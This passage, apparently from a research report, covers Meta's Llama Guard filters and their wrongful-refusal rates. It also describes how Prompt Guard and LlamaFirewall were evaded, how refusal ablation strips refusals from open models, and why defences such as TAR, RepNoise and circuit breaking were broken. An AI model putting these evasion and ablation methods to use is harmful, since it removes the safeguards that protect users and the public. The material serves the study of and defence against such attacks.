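Inan and colleagues gave more technical reasons. Developers could already use moderation services from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, but these were designed for online posts and comments, and none judged a user's request differently from a chatbot's reply. Each service enforced a fixed policy, and developers could not retrain it because they could reach it only through the provider's servers. The services also relied on small models that were less able to interpret text than large language models.

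Neither Meta's announcement of Llama Guard nor the paper's reference list includes the fine-tuning experiments by Gade, Lermen, Qi and their colleagues, so Llama Guard was not an acknowledged response to them. It does address the problem of businesses weakening refusals by accident, but even there, the case that the experiments influenced Meta is weak. Meta was already recommending filters in its Llama 2 guide, and two months is little time to read the experiments, plan a new model, label almost 14,000 examples and publish the result.

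### Four versions and their errors

Meta has updated Llama Guard alongside its main models:

| Version | Release | Base model | Hazard categories | Languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6 | English | No |
| 2 | 2024, for Llama 3 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 11 | Not specified | No |
| 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 | 8 | One image, in a separate version |
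| 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | 14 | The same 8 | Several |

NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) page dates Llama Guard 4 to 29 April 2025. It appears to be the latest version, since the menu beside Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation listed it and nothing newer in August 2026.

From version 2 onwards, Meta took most of Llama Guard's categories from MLCommons, an industry group that was developing a shared list of AI hazards. Version 2 left out elections and defamation because a filter needs current facts to judge whether a claim is false. Version 3 included both, but Meta still recommended more complex systems in its documentation, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, for uses where misjudging such claims would matter most.

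Meta reports two main measures of accuracy. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the filter wrongly labels unsafe. The F1 score combines recall, which is the share of unsafe items that the filter catches, with precision, which is the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1. With each new version, Meta published a comparison with the previous one on an internal test of English text:

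| Test published with | Version tested | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 8.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3 | 0.53 | 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 4 | 0.61 | 11% |

Meta gave only the differences between versions 3 and 4, so the figures for version 3 in the last comparison come from subtraction.

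Each version of Llama Guard had a better F1 score than the one before it when both were run on the same test. But the tests differ so much that scores from one can't be compared with scores from another. The same Llama Guard 3 model had a false positive rate of 4 percent on the 2024 test and 14 percent on the 2025 test. Meta acknowledged that the first comparison was unfair to version 1, because the test covered 11 categories and Meta had trained that version on six.

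Llama Guard's detection rate varied widely by topic and language. Llama Guard 2 missed 4 percent of unsafe replies about violent crimes but 26 percent of those about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of unsafe replies in English but an average of 43 percent in the seven other languages, slightly less than Llama Guard 3 did in those languages.

Outside research had a visible effect on how Meta tested these filters. Meta ran XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' test of over-refusal, on versions 2 and 3, though it had not reported running it on the chat models they criticized. Version 2 had a false positive rate of 8.4 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for version 1. Meta reported that version 3 had a lower rate than version 2 but did not publish the figure. To reduce false positives, it also trained version 3 on harmless prompts that language models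 tend to reject. The sample conversation in its documentation is about killing a process in Linux. Meta did not say that XSTest had prompted the new training.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 requests

Suppose a business receives 10,000 harmless requests, its model gives harmless replies, and it checks those replies with Llama Guard 3. At a false positive rate of 4 percent, the filter would wrongly block 400 replies. At the 14 percent measured in 2025, it would block 1,400. Llama Guard 4, at 11 percent, would block 1,100.

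The business may also check the requests themselves. Llama Guard 3's false positive rate for English prompts was 5.7 percent in Meta's 2024 tests, so this check would wrongly block 570 requests. Together, the two checks would wrongly block between 570 and 970 conversations, depending on how many triggered both.

These numbers are probably higher than most businesses would see. Meta built its earlier tests largely from Anthropic's collection of prompts, many of them written to provoke a bad answer. Questions about delivery times or spreadsheet formulas are easier to recognise as harmless. But even a small error rate matters when harmful requests are rare. If the model also produced 100 unsafe replies, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 93 of them at the recall Meta reported in 2024. It would then have blocked about 493 replies, more than four in five of them harmless.

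Meta measured the same trade-off when it ran Llama Guard 3 with the largest Llama 3 model. In English, checking both prompts and replies cut unsafe answers by 86 percent and raised wrongful refusals by 102 percent. Checking only replies cut unsafe answers by 75 percent and raised wrongful refusals by 25 percent. These changes are relative to the model alone, so their practical effect depends on how often it made each error without Llama Guard. If the model alone gave 100 unsafe answers and 300 wrongful refusals, checking replies would change those numbers to 25 and 375. Checking prompts as well would change them to 14 and 606, which would prevent 11 more unsafe answers but cause 231 more wrongful refusals.

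Meta found a similar pattern in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which tested how models respond to requests for help with cyberattacks. Llama Guard roughly halved the rate at which the largest Llama 3 model helped with such requests. The system wrongly refused 2 percent of borderline requests when Llama Guard checked only replies and 10 percent when it checked prompts too. Meta was training Llama 3 to refuse fewer harmless requests while recommending a filter that could undo part of that work. It disclosed the increase in wrongful refusals and let developers switch off individual Llama Guard categories to reduce them.

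### What happened when outsiders found flaws in the filters

Flaws in companion safeguards such as Llama Guard should be easier to correct than removable refusals, because a business that runs a filter wants it to work and so has a reason to install a better version. In its documentation for Llama Guard 3 and 4, Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities and says it will consider including improvements in later versions. This is a narrower form of its 2023 promise to learn from outsiders.

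An early complaint concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The day after Meta announced Purple Llama, the software developer Simon Willison criticized the company for mentioning this problem only once, in its guide for developers, and for describing it incorrectly. In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, which looks for hidden instructions and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to override a model's safety training. Meta did not credit Willison's criticism when it introduced the tool, so this is a matching change. Meta also had another reason to work on prompt injection, because it was a practical problem for any company that let Llama search the web.

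Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3. In Meta's tests, it caught 99.9 percent of jailbreaks that resembled its training examples and 97.5 percent of those from a different collection. It caught only 71.4 percent of instructions hidden in other material. Meta concluded that Prompt Guard worked well on new kinds of attack.

Later that month, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence reported that trivially changing how a malicious prompt was typed made Prompt Guard label it harmless. The change worked 99.8 percent of the time, according to SC Media. Meta's high scores could still have been accurate for the prompts it tested, since a fixed set of attacks doesn't include changes designed to fool a particular filter. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) classed the flaw as a hazard because it could plausibly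 lead to harm, although nobody had reported any.

Priyanshu had told Meta about the flaw and opened a public report on GitHub the week before he published. He wrote that Meta had acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. Meta later replaced the tool with Prompt Guard 2, which it designed for Llama 4, and told developers to switch to the new version. The first Llama 4 models appeared more than eight months after his report.

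On its documentation page for Prompt Guard 2, Meta describes a "high-performance update" trained on a large collection of known vulnerabilities. It comes in two sizes and uses a simpler pair of labels, "benign" and "malicious". The page does not mention Priyanshu's finding or a correction for it, but Meta puts technical details in a separate model card, so the omission is not evidence that the flaw remained. Based on this page alone, the replacement is a matching change. The record is less clear than the one Meta left for Llama Stack.

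Running Priyanshu's attack and close variants of it on both versions would show how far Meta had corrected the flaw. Hackett and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of six filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard and one from Microsoft. They used two families of evasion techniques and in some cases got every attack past a filter. The result shows that such filters could still be evaded in 2025. It doesn't settle whether Prompt Guard 2 was better than its predecessor, because their abstract refers only to "Prompt Guard", which could mean either version.

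Hackett and colleagues also found that attackers had more success against a filter they could not inspect if they first studied a model they could inspect. Publishing a filter's weights lets outsiders find and report its flaws, but it also lets an attacker practise on an exact copy before attacking a business that uses it.

Trendyol, one of Turkey's largest online retailers, wanted to add language models to its programmers' tools and tested LlamaFirewall, Meta's software for protecting models against prompt injection and insecure code. Trendyol's security staff found that malicious instructions could get past LlamaFirewall if they were disguised or written in Turkish, according to Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025).

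Meta reportedly closed Trendyol's report without fixing the flaws. If so, it clearly failed to act on an outside finding from the kind of honest business it expects to use these tools, but the claim needs confirmation from Meta or from its correspondence with Trendyol. The language weakness is easier to believe because in Meta's own tests a related tool, Llama Guard 4, missed more than half of the unsafe replies in seven languages other than English. Those tests did not include Turkish.

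Even a corrected filter helps only the businesses that install it. In one month, Hugging Face counted about 155,000 downloads of Llama Guard 4, 62,000 of version 3 and nearly 6,000 of version 2. Some businesses may have kept the older versions for practical reasons. Mozilla.ai's connecting software works with Llama Guard 3 but leaves out version 4 because the newer model needs image-processing components that the software doesn't include.

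## Did later releases become harder to strip of refusals by editing the weights?

In June 2024, researchers described refusal ablation, an edit that removes a model's refusals without fine-tuning. Altered copies of popular models have multiplied since. At least one newer model resists the original form of this edit much better than its predecessor, but another kind of edit still works on it. The most careful comparison of older and newer releases does not include Llama or gpt-oss.

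### One direction governs refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, including three versions of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. As a model reads a request, it computes thousands of numbers at each step, known as activations. The researchers recorded these for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

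refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

The activations for a single request also reflect its topic, length and wording. Averaging over many requests cancels out most of those effects and leaves what the harmful requests have in common.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether that difference caused refusal or only accompanied it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction suppressed, they largely stopped refusing, and Meta's filter, Llama Guard 2, labelled many of their answers unsafe. When the researchers added the direction while a model processed harmless requests, the model refused those too. For example, one of Google's Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

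The researchers could also make the suppression permanent by editing the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cost less than $5 in computing, and unlike fine-tuning, it required no examples of harmful answers.

The edit hardly affected general ability. The largest Llama 3 model went from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test, and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. Its score fell further on TruthfulQA, which asks about common falsehoods, from 61.8 to 59.5 percent. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that this test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

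The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model complied with 4.4 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test when it was given its original system prompt, and 62.9 percent without it. Edited Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied about equally often with or without a system prompt. Meta stopped including the Llama 2 prompt by default after complaints that the model refused harmless requests, but this gave up little protection against tampering because anyone who runs the weights can delete a system prompt.

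The experiment gave a more exact picture of the surface-level changes that Qi and colleagues had described by showing that whatever determined whether the model answered or refused was largely separate from its other abilities. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, said that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself, and warned that larger or later models might behave differently. Researchers have since disagreed about whether refusal depends on one direction or several.

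Llama 3.2 is the first version that Meta could realistically have changed in response to the paper's full result. The paper tested the first Llama 3 models, and Llama 3.1 came out about a month after it. Two of its authors had, however, posted early experiments on the smallest Llama 2 chat model in 2023.

### Five older models and their successors

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the creator of Heretic, a free program that automates refusal ablation, has claimed that the traditional edit works easily on older models but often fails on the newest ones. He made this claim while introducing his own replacement, so he had an interest in the old method looking outdated. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart.

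Young compared two classes of edit. Direction-based edits build on work by Arditi and colleagues and remove one or a few directions. Optimisation-based edits adjust the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones. For every model, he used the same search effort and the same limit on how far an edit could change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

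He then gave the original and edited models 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to make the edits. These included the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. He used WildGuard, a model that classifies chatbot replies, to identify refusals. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After an optimisation-based edit |
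|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not consistently harder to strip. In the last two columns, where positive values mean the newer model was harder to strip, the change ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 for the optimisation-based edit.

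The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, come closest to supporting Weidmann. Before editing, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 both refused about 84 percent of the prompts. Direction-based edits left far more refusals in Olmo 3.1, but the optimisation-based edit left only 11 percent in Olmo 3.1 and 13 percent in OLMo 2. Olmo 3.1 was therefore no harder to strip than OLMo 2 for someone who can try both kinds of edit and keep whichever works.

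One direction-based edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90 percent of the prompts, about as many as before, but the optimisation-based edit left it refusing only 0.6 percent. An auditor who had tried only the first edit would have wrongly reported that Google had made the model's refusals hard to remove.

### When a stricter model only looks tougher

Three of the newer originals refused noticeably more than their predecessors before Young edited them. This makes the refusals left over after an edit a poor measure of resistance on their own. Consider two invented models, each given 100 harmful requests:

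| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the edit | 60 | 90 |
| Refusals after the edit | 12 | 18 |
| Share of refusals removed | 80% | 80% |

The newer model's developer made it stricter but did not make its refusals more durable. Editing the weights removed four fifths of the refusals from each model. The newer model still refuses six more requests than the older one after the edit because it refused more to begin with.

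In the Mistral pair, the newer model initially refused 18 points more than the older one. After either class of edit, the two refused at about the same rate, so the edits had removed more refusals from the newer model. In the larger Qwen pair, direction-based edits narrowed the gap slightly, from 13.1 points to 10.7.

Young also measured what share of each original model's refusals survived editing. After direction-based edits, this share was 43 percentage points higher for the newer OLMo model and about 13 points higher for the newer small Qwen model. In the other three pairs, it differed by less than 7 points. Only the OLMo difference was clearly larger than chance variation between runs could explain.

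### How far to trust the comparison

Young's paper is a single-author preprint. He did not register his plan in advance, and he added several analyses after seeing the results. The search for an edit involves chance, but he made each edit to the larger models only once. When he repeated the search on the small Qwen pair, refusal rates moved by a median of 9 points and in one case by 25, and the 14-point increase he had first measured after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. He allowed for this variation in two ways, and the OLMo increase was the only difference in remaining refusals that exceeded this variation under both methods.

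The result also depended on the choice of prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on Young's malicious-code requests, but 7 points lower on prompts from public collections. The small overall increase for Gemma came entirely from the prompts Young had compiled.

Nobody has checked WildGuard against human judgement on replies from edited models. These may differ from the replies it was trained to classify; for example, an edited model may comply but still attach a long warning. OLMo's developer also made WildGuard and trained both on some of the same material. The OLMo increase was 32 points with a second automatic judge, compared with 37 with WildGuard, so the result doesn't depend on WildGuard alone, but two automatic judges can make the same mistake.

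Young tested eight altered copies of these models that other people had posted publicly. Four refused less often than his own best version of the same model, and one copy of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7 percent of the prompts. A more determined attacker could therefore leave fewer refusals than Young's edits did.

Young tested no Llama or gpt-oss pair, which is the biggest gap for judging Meta and OpenAI. His results for the pair from Mistral, the third developer, show no sign that the newer model was harder to strip of refusals. Within the five pairs, the models differ in size, design and training as well as age, so a difference between them need not come from safety work.

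### What is known about Llama

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) provide the closest evidence on Llama in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They tested one fixed form of refusal ablation, aimed at cybersecurity requests, on 24 models. They rated the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 highly susceptible, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 partially susceptible and Llama 4 Scout resistant. In order of release, these three models appear steadily more resistant.

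The models also grew at each step. Scout has 109 billion parameters but activates only some of them for each piece of text. Hadetskyi and colleagues found models with this design more resistant on average. Two small Llama 3.2 models were still highly susceptible, although they are newer than Llama 3.1. Size doesn't explain everything either. Within one generation of Qwen models, the edit cut refusals by 39 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and by 1 point in the 14-billion-parameter version. Three Llama models cannot establish a trend when models released together can differ that much.

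The results for the other Llama 4 model, Maverick, are inconsistent. Hadetskyi and colleagues write that its refusals collapsed in every subject they tested, but their list of models rates it only partially susceptible. They counted refusals by searching for 31 stock patterns such as "I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently. They work for a security company that wants models that won't refuse to help with authorised hacking tests, so they were looking for a narrow edit that would leave other refusals in place.

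They acknowledge that "resistant" may therefore mean only that a model did not separate cybersecurity from other subjects clearly enough for their narrow edit to work. They add that other tools can remove refusals from models that withstood the edit. These tools remove refusals on every subject, which was a drawback for their purposes but would suit most people who want an unrestricted model. They rated Mistral Small resistant, but Young's edits cut refusals in a closely related version from 74 percent to as little as 4 percent.

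Llama 3.3 is a similar case. Dombrowski and colleagues stripped it of refusals by ablation in 2025. In May 2026, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove its safeguards in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The Financial Times did not report a refusal rate or check whether the model had lost any ability, so its test cannot be compared with Young's. The test does show that partial resistance to one edit gave Llama 3.3 little practical protection.

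The evidence for Llama 4 consists of one rating of Scout as resistant and a contradictory result for Maverick. A fair test would apply several kinds of edit, more than once each, to Llama 2, 3 and 4 models of similar size, and compare the results with how often the original models refused.

### Ten times as many altered models

The number of models on Hugging Face with their refusals ablated, known as abliterated models, rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. They outnumbered models stripped of refusals by other methods. Weidmann, who released Heretic in 2025, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

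These numbers reflect demand and convenience more than the strength of any model's refusals. People can post many altered copies of one original, and one person may download the same copy repeatedly. The figures for Heretic also come from its creator. Still, Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says an ordinary user with a cheap laptop can now make an edit that once took specialist knowledge.

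A developer gains little by making refusals harder for the average user to edit out unless the most skilled users can't remove them either, because one person can share a stripped copy with everyone else.

Some demand for unrestricted models is legitimate. Police may want one to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers use them to look for weaknesses. But WXXI News also reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, which gave developers a political as well as a scientific reason to respond.

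### Resistance by accident or design

A newer model can be harder to strip of refusals even if its developer didn't intend that. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes one way this could happen. Developers often train models on refusals that begin the same way, such as with "I'm sorry". Each example then pushes the model's activations in much the same direction, which leaves one direction for an attacker to remove. Refusals with different openings push in different directions, so removing just one weakens refusal less.

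Labunets measures the variety of openings with a simple ratio:

variety = 1 / share of refusals that begin with the most common first word or word fragment

The measure is 1 if every refusal begins the same way and 4 if the most common beginning accounts for a quarter of them. In Young's experiments, refusals were harder to remove by ablating a single direction when their openings were more varied. He tested this only on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. He mentions variety in openings as a possible explanation for the larger OLMo pair but did not measure it there.

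A developer might vary its refusals simply to make them sound less mechanical. When Meta trained Llama 3, for instance, it rewrote refusals for tone and gave user experience as a reason. Hadetskyi and colleagues explain Scout's resistance to ablation by its design and the way a model learns to refuse, and neither explanation requires Meta to have been trying to stop ablation. Unless Meta tied that resistance to the finding, it is at most a change that matches the finding, and a doubtful one given the result for Maverick.

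When the Financial Times asked about its tests, Google replied that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models". Google pointed to its pre-release safety evaluations but did not claim to have made Gemma 4 harder to edit. Alice, which helped run the tests, had not told Google or Meta about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper.

Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that Meta assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. That policy could stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model, but assessing a model's abilities does not make its refusals harder to remove.

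## Could developers have shipped safeguards that survive modification?

Google told the Financial Times that abliteration was a problem for every open model, which is a fair defence if no remedy existed. Researchers began publishing possible remedies in 2024. Other researchers soon broke the early ones, and the best known early remedy also ruined the model's arithmetic. A stronger method followed in August 2025, but it keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model and does not prevent users from removing its refusals.

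### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the attack part of the training. They designed their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly to stop a model from giving out expert knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It works like this:

1. The researchers suppress the hazardous knowledge with an ordinary method, which pushes the model's activations towards random values when it reads hazardous text. On its own, this is easy to undo.
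2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.
3. They measure how much of the knowledge the attacked copy has recovered.
4. They adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would recover less, while changing its handling of harmless text as little as possible.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with other simulated attacks, 750 times in all.

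The adjustment in step 4 tries to make one number as small as possible:

penalty = a × knowledge recovered by the simulated attacks + b × damage on harmless text

The researchers choose a and b. For biology they set a to 4 and b to 1, which gave resistance more weight than ability.

The way the researchers measured recovery also mattered. When they trained the model to make the attacker's predictions wrong, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. They got better results by training the model so that an attacked copy would be as uncertain as possible about the next word.

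Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and attacked the result in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent:

| Subject | Hazardous questions, original model | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | Other subjects, original model | Other subjects, with TAR |
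|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With earlier methods, the same attacks had raised the biology score back above 60 percent. But TAR lowered scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a company whose customers compare models by such scores.

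The researchers also tried TAR on refusals, with much weaker results. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against the ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. By the researchers' own figures, TAR was a poor fix for the removable refusals that outsiders had found in Llama 2.

### The same attacks, run five times

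Xiangyu Qi had led the 2023 study of how harmless fine-tuning weakens Llama 2's safeguards. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested two of these defences, TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

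Qi's team took the protected models that the developers had published and repeated the developers' attacks with their original code. The RepNoise code had always presented the training examples in the same order. The team shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2.

TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks had no effect and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each passed 60 percent, close to the score of the original Llama 3.

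The developers' figures all fell within the range of the new results, so nobody had misreported anything. The developers had measured what an attack does on a given run, but an attacker can repeat it and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it five times has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Small changes to the fine-tuning settings made the attacks on TAR succeed more reliably. The team concluded that this was because TAR made the first steps of fine-tuning so unstable that they could spoil an attack, but did little to resist an attack that got past them. Tamirisa's team had seen a similar pattern in an early version of TAR and had tried to train it away.

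Qi and colleagues also found much more damage than the multiple-choice scores had shown. With TAR, Llama 3's score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent on school mathematics problems and from 54.7 to 21.1 percent on a programming test. The model often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions about biology. It also became more likely to follow harmful instructions in general, complying with 18.8 percent of those in one test, up from 4.3 percent. A developer that shipped this model would have weakened its existing refusals in order to protect a narrower set of facts.

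The critique quotes TAR's developers as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In their revised paper, they claim "hundreds of steps", cite the critique and thank several of its authors for useful discussions. Qi's team recommended that developers of such defences state exactly which attacks they have tested, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

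The gap between developers' claims and outsiders' results extends well beyond these two methods. Casper and colleagues write in their 2026 survey of open problems that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences last several hundred steps in outside tests. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. Newer defences seem to have fared no better, judging by the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

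### Protecting refusal from a direct edit

TAR and RepNoise were defences against fine-tuning. Refusal ablation needs a different defence, because it involves no further training.

One approach is latent adversarial training. While the model processes a request, the trainer disturbs its activations in whatever way makes it most likely to misbehave, then adjusts the weights until it behaves well despite the disturbance. If the disturbance suppresses the refusal direction, the model has to learn to refuse without it.

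A developer could also spread refusal across the whole answer, so it doesn't depend on the first few words. This could be done by adding examples in which the model starts to comply and then stops, or in which it explains at length why it won't help. An attacker would then have more than one signal to remove. Labunets's experiment with varied openings, on one very small model, gives this some support.

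Circuit breaking, a related method, has been tested more. It trains the model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the usual ones, which scrambles how the model processes that text. It has little effect on ordinary conversation, where Tamirisa and colleagues measured a score of 8.0 for Llama 3 with circuit breaking and 8.1 without it. After fine-tuning attacks, however, harmful prompts succeeded against the circuit-breaking version 84.8 percent of the time, more often than against Meta's ordinary refusal training.

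These were fine-tuning attacks, so they don't show how well circuit breaking would resist ablation. Casper and colleagues see this as a gap in the field, because researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning and not yet against determined attackers who change the model in other ways, such as small, targeted weight edits like refusal ablation. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* extends the criticism to attacks that leave the weights unchanged and manipulate prompts or activations while the model runs, which require far fewer resources.

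A defence against one kind of edit would also offer little protection by itself, as Young's results for Olmo 3.1 showed. Developers could have experimented with latent adversarial training or longer refusals, and perhaps should have, but they had no evidence that either would withstand an attacker who could choose among several tools.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences start with a model that has already learned how to answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent that learning. They worked at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, which builds open models for research. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The models had the same design and differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from the training data.

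The target was knowledge relevant to biological threats, and the full filter worked in stages:

1. Meta's Llama 3.3 read 24,453 documents on such subjects and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92 percent contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and rejected those it judged hazardous.

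The strictest version skipped the third stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, 8.4 percent of those in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the third stage in the final phase and removed 5 percent of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions Tamirisa's team used, but first removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. This was necessary because always choosing the longest option scored 46 percent on the full set. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores in subjects other than biology did not fall.

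The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. In a test relevant to honest businesses, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

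In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the paper, however, he and his co-authors acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very much, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Their four attacks took 17 hours on two processors. In a later study, Aaron Maiwald and his co-authors put the price of one such attack at about $50 and treated 10,000 steps as roughly the number needed to restore the filtered knowledge.

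O'Brien and colleagues think finding training data would be the more serious obstacle for an attacker. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker would need expert help to assemble the dangerous material itself. The researchers did not measure how much this would hinder an attacker.

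### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Anyone could supply information in the same way by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

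Circuit breaking addressed this weakness by disrupting the processing of hazardous text, wherever it came from. A model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. The researchers point out that a person with a search engine can read the papers without a model, so a model that only repeats papers it is given adds little. A model that can connect many papers and explain how to apply them would add more, but their multiple-choice questions did not test that ability.

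Filtering also doesn't protect a model's refusals. When other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, some of their models were easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs few facts to be rude or to try to comply with a bad request, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. If they are right, filtering could keep a model stripped of its refusals from explaining how to make a pathogen more infectious, but it would still write a scam email.

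The models tested were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and had not been trained as chatbots. Even without filtering, they scored about 50 percent on the full set of biology questions. It was therefore unclear whether the same filtering would work on a much more capable model.

### Protein models and an $80 repair

The best evidence on scale comes from protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins the way text models learn from sentences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied these models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of the researchers, including one of the two senior authors, work at the UK AI Security Institute. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and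 other complex organisms out of its training data.

Maiwald's team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested whether each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effect of a mutation and work out which parts of a folded protein touch.

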